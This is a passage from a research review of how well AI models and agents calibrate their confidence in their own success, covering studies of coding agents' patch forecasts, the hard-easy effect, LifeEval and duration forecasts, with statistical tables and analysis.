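| | After, looking for bugs | +26 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | +77 | 77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After the work | +55 | 66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
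| | After, looking for bugs | +40 | 53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | +37 | 38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After the work | +34 | 37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | +20 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Before starting work, Gemini estimated its probability of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could show almost no difference between easier and harder tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for tasks the model failed were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for tasks it passed were below 30%.

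All three models discriminated better between successes and failures before the work than after it, even though the reviewing agents could see the finished patch. In a task on dark mode in the browser qutebrowser, the agent that had seen only the repository gave a 45% chance of success because the right setting would be hard to identify without outside documentation. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. The intervals overlap so much that none of these before-and-after differences is significant by itself. The 22 to 35 successes per model are enough to establish a large average overestimate but too few to measure discrimination precisely.

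In a smaller test with 25 patches per condition, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

### Doubt that grows in the middle

The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as the work went on. GPT's average was 67% a quarter of the way through, 63% at the halfway point and 47% at three-quarters. At the same points, Gemini's was 87%, 80% and 67%, and Claude's was 58%, 37% and 17%. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

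Kaddour and colleagues found that average confidence in the runs that eventually succeeded stayed within 5 points of average confidence in those that failed throughout, so growing doubt did little to identify the failures. Claude's confidence fell more in the successful runs (46 points) than in the failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but its estimates were still 45 points too high at the last check.

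A model's average estimate can change without its judgment getting better or worse. Claude's estimates were on average 10 points too high at the halfway mark and 10 points too low at three-quarters, so at some point in between they had no directional bias. Its AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, was 0.52 at both checks, where 0.5 is chance.

The Sonnet models in the earlier study grew more confident over a task, while Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident. This may be partly because the later study used harder tasks. The question also differed. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had an agent judge a partial record and prompted it to consider signs of confusion.

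Doubt in the middle of a task is sometimes informative. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested GLM-4.7 and two Qwen3.5 models and found that their confidence partway through predicted the outcome better on coding tasks than on web research. Its explanation is that a coding agent changes files as it goes, so an early mistake constrains later steps, while a research agent can more easily drop one line of search and start another.

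### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers that their job was to find problems, and asked for a probability only afterward. This lowered the average overestimate by 13 to 15 percentage points in all three models, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most patches in a set of tasks fail, lower estimates will look better calibrated even if the reviewer has learned nothing about which ones fail. To check for this, the researchers compared each patch's estimate under the ordinary prompt with its estimate under the bug-finding prompt, and averaged the drop separately for passing and failing patches. Equal drops mean that the prompt only lowers estimates, regardless of whether the patch works. A larger drop on failing patches means that searching for bugs also gave the reviewer information about which patches were bad.

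| Model | Drop on passing patches (points) | Drop on failing patches (points) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt only shifted the estimates, and recalibrating its ordinary estimates gave a much better result without the extra search. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have added information, and their AUROCs rose, but neither difference is statistically significant. For example, in a failed patch to the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave an 85% probability of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the new field out of the response, and gave 25%.

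Agreement between models was a poor safeguard against wrong predictions. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, where an estimate above 50% counts as predicting a pass. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Gemini's estimates were nearly all close to 100%, so when the models agreed, they almost always predicted a pass. Gemini's patches passed on only 22 tasks, so if a shared prediction had to be right about all three models' patches to count as correct, at most about a quarter of them could have been correct.

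With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. Correct agreements therefore rose from about 11% to about 17% of all tasks, while wrong ones fell from about 76% to about 27%. The change can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the comparison is also between forecasts made before the work and reviews of finished patches. But when models all lean strongly towards "pass", their agreement adds little evidence to a single model's judgement.

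### How much of the error points one way

Kaddour and colleagues report both the average excess and the ECE but don't work out how they relate. The ECE averages the absolute values of the bins' gaps, while the average excess includes their signs, so the ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of the average excess. The two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions.

Comparing each model's excess with its ECE suggests that the miscalibration is almost entirely overconfidence. After the work, GPT's excess was 38 points by its rounded averages (39 in the table), out of an ECE of 42. Claude's was 34 out of 37, and Gemini's was 55 out of 66. Bins where the estimates were too low add to the ECE but subtract from the excess, so their contribution to the ECE is half the difference between the two. That is about 2 points for GPT and Claude and about 6 for Gemini. Before the work,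 these bins contributed half a point or less for all three models.

The ECE doesn't show how much noise the estimates contain. If 35% of patches pass, a reviewer with no noise that gives every patch 73% has an ECE of 38 points. A noisy reviewer might give each patch either 53% or 93% at random, with equal probability. About 35% pass in each group, so the gaps are 18 and 58 points, and the ECE is again 38. A reviewer that made the same errors every time, giving 93% to long patches and 53% to short ones, would also have an ECE of 38 if half the patches were long and length had nothing to do with passing.

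The Brier score does reflect these differences. For finished patches, subtracting the squared directional bias from the Brier score leaves task-specific error and run-to-run noise combined. The last column shows the score a reviewer would get by reporting the model's true average pass rate for every patch.

| Model, after the work | Brier score | Squared directional bias | Task-specific error and noise together | Always reporting the true average |
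|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Directional bias makes up roughly a third to a half of the squared error, compared with about nine-tenths of the ECE for GPT and Claude. Wrong judgments about individual patches can cancel out within an ECE bin, but not in the Brier score. The experimenters would have needed several estimates of the same patch to separate the remaining error into recurring misreadings and variation between answers, but they report only one for each combination of model and prompt.

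An AUROC near 0.5 is a separate problem from the average excess. Even with exactly the right constant subtracted, all three models' reviews would have larger squared errors than a fixed number that ignores the patch. GPT did better before the work. Its score without the bias would have been 0.21, slightly below the 0.23 for a fixed number.

### Five estimates and up to 32 attempts

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) came closer to the design that can separate all three parts. In October 2026, it compared the large model GLM-5.2 with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on terminal tasks, where an agent works by typing commands. Each model read a task's instructions, without access to the environment, and estimated its chance of success five times. It then attempted the task up to 32 times.

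All three models were overconfident. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, average estimates exceeded success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are harder for all three, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, but it succeeded in about 73% of attempts there, and reporting 73% for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.20.

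Suvarna and colleagues average the five estimates and don't report their spread, so the run-to-run noise is unknown, although they had the data to measure it. Two tasks that they describe in detail give an idea of task-specific error. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on a task about token authentication and failed all 32 attempts. On a task that used MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning models, it estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. These estimates were too high by 88 and 15 points. Subtracting the model's average overestimate of 41 points leaves errors of +47 and −26, which include any noise left after averaging five estimates. Correcting for the model's usual overconfidence would therefore still have left the authentication estimate far too high, and would have pushed the MLflow estimate below zero.

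These are hand-picked examples, so they may not be typical.

### People and models on the same questions

Unlike these studies, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people. It covered football results, Academy Awards, hand-drawn sketches and two sets of trivia, and used chatbots available between late 2023 and early 2025. One trivia test had 22 questions, each with two possible answers. After three practice questions with feedback, 110 people and each chatbot, run 100 times, predicted how many they would get right. They estimated the number again after answering.

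| | Correct answers | Predicted before | Estimated after | Average signed error before | Average absolute error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | +3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | +4.9 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | −2.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | +1.6 | 2.5 |

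People looked well calibrated on average because some were much too confident, others were much too modest, and their errors cancelled out. A typical person was off by 3.5 questions. ChatGPT-4o's average absolute error was about the same size, but its signed error was almost as large, so it must have overestimated itself in nearly every run. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated itself just as consistently.

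Each chatbot did the same test 100 times, so the noise in its predictions can also be estimated. ChatGPT-4o's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.9 questions across runs, compared with an average overestimate of 3.3. The mean squared error uses the squares of these figures, so noise contributes about 0.8 and bias about 11. The 0.8 may overstate the noise, because the order of the questions and the results of the practice round could differ between runs. These figures cover only one overall forecast on one quiz, and confidence in individual answers could be much less stable.

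People were not consistently better than the models at discrimination. On this quiz, the AUROC was 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.62 for Gemini, 0.57 for ChatGPT, 0.50 for people and 0.48 for Claude Haiku 3.5. On the sketches, it was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini.

In the most quoted result, also from the sketches, Gemini recognised an average of 0.9 out of 20, having predicted 10.0, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.4. People recognised 12.4 and lowered their estimate from 13.1 to 12.9. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Bittel reports that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task. The trivia results don't fit that summary, because both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores after answering, while people became so pessimistic that their average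 estimate fell below the 11 correct answers that guessing would produce.

### Models of 2026

Newer models have narrowed the gap on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test from July, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 both reached about 0.07, but a human tester did better than any model.

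Models have mostly remained overconfident on agent tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) compared three ways of eliciting confidence from agents, and stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three. The scores were still useful for ranking, unlike most of those that Kaddour and colleagues collected. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (October 2026) reports an ECE of 0.19 for GPT-5.5 on 46 terminal tasks. It doesn't report whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, but the ECE implies that average confidence differed from the success rate by at most 19 points, about half of GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence on the SWE-bench Pro repairs.

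*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a simulated home. Before each of 100 tasks, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated the probability that this forecast was exactly right. The models generally expected to meet nearly all the requirements, and their confidence generally exceeded their accuracy. Part of this overconfidence may come from the test's design, because the simulator was set to make some actions fail and a model could hardly foresee those failures.

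These models were much better than the coding agents at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87 before starting work. One likely reason is that their tasks ranged from simple gestures, such as waving, to chores with several goals in a fixed order. Failures are easier to predict in such a mixed set than among repairs that are nearly all hard. The models' estimates of final completion fell as they worked but were still generally too high at the end.

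A model can also greatly overestimate its chances of solving research problems and still rank those problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved 9 of them, or 10%.

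The estimates were too high in every bin, so the ECE of 0.51 equals the average excess of 51 points. The squared bias, calculated as for the coding agents, is 0.26, about three-quarters of the Brier score of 0.35. Yet the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have saved time by starting with the problems it rated most likely to be solved and ignoring the percentages themselves. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems.

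The way the model chose its problems also inflates the 51-point excess. A forecaster that picks the tasks with its highest estimates will pick many that it overrated by chance, so its forecasts for those tasks would be too high even if its forecasts for all tasks were right on average. The excess therefore combines the model's general overconfidence with this selection effect, and the experiment cannot separate them because it has no estimates for the rejected problems.

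The clearest exception among the newest models is in *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test in which agents used satellite records to answer questions about changes in land use. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol all stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted. Their AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.79. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 94% of the questions that agents could answer by calculation, with an average confidence of 71%, and on 79% of those that required a map, with an average confidence of 63%.

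## When the direction of the error changes

An agent can be overconfident on one set of tasks and underconfident on another without changing how it judges them. Suppose it produces its estimates by this formula:

report = 0.6 + 0.25 × (true rate − 0.6)

The agent starts from 60% and moves only a quarter of the way towards the true success rate.

| True success rate | Report | Error |
|---|---|---|
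| 0.2 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Over all five tasks, the errors average zero, so the agent has no directional bias and all of its error is task-specific. On the two hardest tasks, the same reports are 22.5 points too high on average, and directional bias makes up nine-tenths of the mean squared error. The same agent would therefore appear overconfident on a benchmark of hard tasks and underconfident on a benchmark of easy ones.

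Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own scores on difficult tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, and attributed this to people's imperfect knowledge of how they did. If someone can't tell how a quiz went, the most reasonable guess is near their usual score, which will be too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one.

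The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested passed only 22% to 35% of their tasks, so some of their overconfidence could have come from this effect. How much depends on how strongly the agents' reports change with difficulty and on what error remains at a fixed difficulty.

### How noise produces a hard-easy effect

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) tries to resolve a contradiction in the psychology of judgment. Researchers who sorted people's estimates by the true probability found them too cautious, while researchers who sorted the questions by stated confidence found people overconfident. The paper reanalyses three studies and gets both results from the same data, depending on how the data are sorted. Both results also appear in a model in which people make a true judgment and then add random error when they report it.

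In a simple example, an agent's true success rate is 30% on half of its tasks and 70% on the other half. The agent reports the correct rate four times in five and, at random, the other rate one time in five.

- Sorted by true rate, the 70% tasks get an average report of 62% and the 30% tasks get 38%. The agent looks underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.
- Sorted by report, the tasks given 70% succeed 62% of the time and the tasks given 30% succeed 38% of the time. The reports now look too extreme.

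The agent's reports average 50%, the same as its average success rate, so it has no overall bias. Its only fault is that it sometimes picks the wrong figure at random. Averaging many answers to the same question still would not make it accurate, because the averages would settle at 62% and 38%. In the three-part split, task-specific error accounts for a fifth of its squared error and run-to-run noise for the rest.

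In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued that much of the evidence for the hard-easy effect in people was an artefact of measurement. They reviewed quizzes in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident on this scale, and someone who is only guessing can't be underconfident. If a person is rightly certain but reports their confidence with some random error, the error can only lower the rating.

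Calculating overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy creates another artefact. Suppose a person takes four quizzes, with a true accuracy and a stated confidence of 75% on each. By luck, they score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. Their measured overconfidence is then −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, which correlates perfectly with how hard the quizzes appear from the scores, even though neither the person nor the actual difficulty changed.

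When Juslin and colleagues corrected for both artefacts in data from their own laboratory, the slope of overconfidence on accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20. The second figure had a margin of error of 0.27, so the remaining effect could have been zero.

They also found that overconfidence depended on who chose the questions. In 95 samples of questions that experimenters selected, people were 73% confident and 64% right. In 35 samples drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, people were again 73% confident but 72% right. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, and on those questions a rule of thumb that usually works will fail. Benchmark makers who keep only the tasks that current models fail may be selecting in a similar way.

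Harvey (1997) disputed that overconfidence was just an artefact, arguing that some of it remains when the questions are fairly sampled, and that advocates of the noise explanation were using "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. Juslin and colleagues challenged such critics, saying they themselves could not find one study with randomly sampled two-answer questions, more than 75% correct answers and significant overconfidence. Above 75%, the artefacts push towards underconfidence, so overconfidence in that range would be much better evidence of a real bias.

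Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect must appear. Let d be a person's accuracy on a test and f their average confidence. Across many tests,

covariance of d and (f − d) = covariance of d and f − variance of d

The hard-easy effect occurs when this quantity is negative, which is guaranteed if confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. People who answer at random meet this condition. So do perfectly calibrated people, because good luck on a test raises their accuracy but not their confidence. If the true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect could disappear only if the random error in people's reports had a variance of at least 0.167. Estimates of the actual variance range from 0.015 to 0.03.

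So a hard-easy effect in a language model is very weak evidence about what causes it. It is more useful to measure the effect's size, using an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on the same lucky or unlucky answers.

### LifeEval, a test with known difficulty

Michael and colleagues built such a test, called LifeEval. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25. It then guesses the age at which he will die and states how confident it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. The researchers varied the person's sex, the age already reached and the allowed error, which was 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used the US Social Security Administration's life tables to calculate the true probability that each guess would fall within the allowed error. Luck therefore doesn't affect the score, and the difficulty of each question is known exactly,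 as one minus the probability that the best possible guess would fall within the allowed error.

When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models were 34.2% confident on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and the true probability was 92.0%. The models went from overconfident by 25 points to underconfident by 12 points on questions that differed only in difficulty. Their confidence rose by 0.56 points for each point that the true probability rose, a little over half of the adjustment they should have made.

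The models behind that average differ widely. Michael and colleagues calculated each model's hard-easy coefficient, which is how much its overconfidence rises per unit of difficulty. At 0, confidence falls exactly as fast as the questions get harder, and at 1 it doesn't change. The last column uses the coefficient to estimate each model's error at a fixed difficulty, where the best guess has a 50% chance of being close enough.

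| Model | True probability | Stated confidence | Average error (points) | Hard-easy coefficient | Estimated error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | −1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | −4 | 0.33 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | +10 | 0.19 | +11 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | +5 | 0.60 | +9 |
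| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | +27 | 1.00 | +34 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | −1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Average of six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | +14 | 0.73 | +19 |

After adjusting for question difficulty, the models marketed as reasoning models had almost no bias, while the chat models still had a large one. Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident however hard the question was. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest in the table to having a fixed bias. Its confidence followed difficulty well but was about 10 points too high throughout.

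Some models may have memorised the answers, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this and found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of o3's. But they found it in only 0.1% of answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which also showed no bias in either direction, so memorised tables can't be the whole explanation.

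### Overconfidence on easy questions

Models that did well on LifeEval didn't always do well elsewhere. The same eleven models answered BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia questions. Ten of them were right more than 75% of the time, and nine of those ten were overconfident, by 8 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was right on 85% of the questions and 99% confident. The tenth model, o3, was right on 86% and 83% confident.

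This overconfidence despite high accuracy on two-choice questions is roughly the result that Juslin and colleagues couldn't find in people. The match is imperfect because the questions weren't a random sample from a defined population, and any wrong answers in the key would make a model look overconfident. But the hard-easy effect can't easily explain the result.

All but one of the models were underconfident on a set of reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 95% of them with a confidence of 73%, whereas on BoolQ it was right on 83% with a confidence of 93%. The SAT questions were easier for it, but the format was also different. Models gave a single confidence figure for each BoolQ answer but had to divide 100% among four options on the SAT questions, which may have led them to assign some confidence to the three options they didn't choose.

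Models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. GLM-5.2 was overconfident on terminal tasks that it completed 73% of the time, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident on the map questions in *EarthRecord*, 79% of which it answered correctly. The tests differ in most other ways, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the models. Still, a success rate alone isn't enough to predict the direction of the error.

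### Flat confidence on other tests

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the hard-easy effect, using physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. All three models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did in Moore and Healy's experiments.

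With an ordinary prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet got 29% of expert physics questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 56 points. On high-school biology, it got 90% right, with an ECE of 2 points. If all the calibration error in physics came from overconfidence, Claude's average confidence was about 85% in physics, the hardest subject, and close to 90% in biology, the easiest.

The models were then asked how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, without having to give the answers. Claude's ECE fell from 56 to 17 points on expert physics but rose from 4 to 17 on college biology, which it found easy. The paper's plots show lower confidence under this prompt for all three models, so the prompt seems to have reduced Claude's large overestimate on hard questions but made it underestimate itself on easy ones. A test with only expert questions would have missed the second effect.

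The labels "high school" and "college" were poor guides to difficulty. Claude did slightly better on college physics than on high-school physics. Testing whether confidence follows difficulty therefore requires measuring difficulty for the specific model.

*Beyond Confidence* compares twelve models' confidence with their accuracy on a standard set of tasks and a hard set, which included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The models' average rescaled confidence minus their accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +41 points on the standard tasks and from +20 to +63 points on the hard ones. The difference was higher on the hard tasks for every model, rising from −2.5 to +20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from +11 to +37 for GPT-5.2 mini, and from +10 to +34 for Gemini 3 Flash.

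Eleven of the twelve models were overconfident even on the standard tasks, which suggests a bias toward overconfidence beyond the hard-easy effect. The sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy call for some caution, because *Beyond Confidence* rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. If a model only used ratings from 6 to 10, its 8 became 0.5. If the gaps are still comparable across models, they depend on more than difficulty. Claude got 28% of the hard questions right and Gemini got 52%, yet Claude's gap was smaller.

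The direction of the error also changed with the wording of the question. *Beyond Confidence* inverted effort ratings so that low effort counted as a forecast of success. On the standard tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence ratings were 25 points too optimistic, while its inverted effort ratings for the same answers were 12 points too pessimistic. An effort rating isn't a probability, so the 12-point figure depends on the conversion, but the result illustrates how much the apparent bias can depend on the question and the scale.

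The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least competent people to overestimate themselves most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested for it in six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Mistral 7B, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were most overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and better calibrated or even underconfident about Python and JavaScript. Weaker models also overestimated themselves more than stronger ones.

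Confidence that hardly changes from one language to another would produce this pattern. The authors leave open whether the effect is purely statistical. Most languages had around 1,000 questions, though Ceylon had only 90. A thousand questions is enough to measure accuracy to within a couple of percentage points, so chance is probably a small part of the effect.

The paper's correlations are harder to use than its plots because they measure stated confidence minus a relative score, rather than minus accuracy. The relative score comes from repeatedly asking the model which of two questions it was more confident about, then ranking the questions the way chess players are ranked. The difference between stated confidence and this score was larger where performance was better, with a correlation of 0.78, which seems to contradict the headline finding if the difference is read as overconfidence.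 The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models. A p-value of about two in a hundred million isn't possible for that correlation with six data points, so at least the figures for models must be wrong.

### Predicted scores on hidden tests

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked coding agents to score their own work, in the same project that produced their forecasts of duration. They used ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then measure the share of the original behaviour that the new program reproduces.

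In an early round, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to finish each task by printing a score from 0 to 100, "estimated from your own sense of effort". Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the hidden tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61%. Both overrated themselves by about 20 points, close to the 21 points that Cole and colleagues found on a different benchmark. The scores had little correlation with the results, and the agents rated even failed work highly.

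In a later round, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used newer models and asked "How well did you do?" in a separate message after the model finished the work. GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

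Opus 5's low self-ratings are weak evidence of modesty, because it passed 96.8% of the hidden tests, compared with 82% for Sol. A run that passes 97% of its tests can be overrated by at most 3 points, so almost any uncertainty will make it look underrated. The exception was a task to rebuild PHP, the programming language. Both agents had signs that the work had gone badly, and both estimated their scores at around 70, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5. Opus 5's rating for this failed program was only about 16 points below the 86 it gave a near-perfect one, although their real scores differed by at least 80 points. These are a few selected runs, but they suggest that Opus 5's self-ratings vary little with quality and look low mainly because its real scores are usually near the maximum. On a harder benchmark, it would probably overrate itself.

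Sol's overconfidence is harder to explain this way. Its average was high enough to leave more room to underestimate than to overestimate, but it still overestimated.

Both the models and the prompt changed between rounds, which also weakens the comparison. The early prompt asked for a score based on effort, which an agent could read as "how hard did you try?" The later prompt asked the agent how well it had done after it handed in its work, which can suggest that something is wrong. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may therefore come from the wording. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko agreed to run the missing comparisons. The contrast between Opus 5 and Sol is more reliable because both answered the same question about the same tasks, although each ran in its own company's software (Claude Code for Opus, Codex for Sol).

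### Forecasts of duration

Sol was overconfident about its scores but far too pessimistic about its speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko assembled 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks and had Sol and Claude Fable 5 forecast how long they would take to complete each one. Among the 260 runs that scored at least 95%, Fable's forecasts were 3.1 times too long and Sol's were 9.9 times too long.

These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Both agents overestimated short tasks the most, and some of their forecasts for long tasks were about right. A quarter of the tasks were single science questions from a multiple-choice exam, which an agent can answer quickly. With more day-long jobs and fewer exam questions, both ratios would probably have been smaller.

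The early round on ProgramBench shows how an average can mislead. The agents had to print a forecast before they started.

| Agent | Average forecast | Average runtime | Forecast ÷ runtime | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 1.16 | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 4.12 | 1% | 0.19 |

Opus looks well calibrated and GPT-5.5 looks hopeless. The slope, however, is almost the same. It is the b in

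log(forecast) = a + b × log(runtime)

A tenfold increase in runtime raises the forecast tenfold if b = 1 and leaves it unchanged if b = 0. At b = 0.24, it raises the forecast by a factor of only 1.7, and at b = 0.19 by a factor of 1.5.

Both agents forecast roughly an hour and a half for nearly every task, and Opus happened to take about that long on average, though its runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes. If Opus's forecast for an 85-minute run was 1.16 times the actual time, a slope of 0.24 implies that its forecast was about six times the actual time for the shortest run and about two-thirds of the actual time for the longest. On runs under 25 minutes, Opus did overestimate as badly as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

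A low slope is partly due to luck, not just the forecaster's errors. The same agent may take 20 minutes on one attempt and 60 on the next because of a bug it could not have foreseen. This luck spreads out the runtimes without affecting the forecasts, which flattens the slope, just as noise flattened the reports in the example with 30% and 70% tasks. To remove this effect, an experimenter would compare forecasts with the average runtime over several runs.

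In the later round, giving the agents more information about a task did not improve their calibration. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave them either the task description alone, the description and documentation, or both along with the program itself to try out. Sol's forecasts got longer as it learned more, but it tended to stop after about 30 minutes whatever the task, so knowing how hard a task was did little to help it predict when it would finish.

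The agents allowed for being faster than people when they estimated how long a task would take, but not by enough. In 4,100 fresh sessions, the researchers asked how long a task would take "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Estimates for the human were three to four times longer than the agents' estimates for themselves, so the agents were not simply repeating how long people take. They claimed no speed advantage on short tasks, where they overestimated most, and roughly a tenfold advantage on long ones.

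Changing "complete" to "finish" in the question shifted the estimates by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol. Fable's forecasts for ProgramBench stayed within about 20% over three repetitions, while Sol's varied 2.5 times as much. These shifts are small compared with errors by factors of 3.1 and 9.9, so most of the error in duration does not come from noise between repeated askings.

### Models that expect to finish too soon

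Garikaparthi had earlier found errors in both directions on 68 much shorter tasks, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated the time, with median forecasts of 0.78 of the actual time for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 for OLMo3-7B.

The error in OLMo3-7B's forecasts also changed direction as the tasks got harder. Its forecasts were 1.15 times the actual runtime on trivial tasks and 1.79 times on easy ones, but 0.69 times on hard tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. Across all tasks, its forecasts did not correlate with runtime, which again suggests a nearly fixed set of guesses that are too long for quick tasks and too short for slow ones.

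GPT-5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with runtime, but the model seems to have relied on how difficult a task sounds. Garikaparthi picked eleven pairs in which the task labelled harder was quicker. GPT-5 correctly predicted which task would take longer in two of the eleven pairs, significantly worse than chance.

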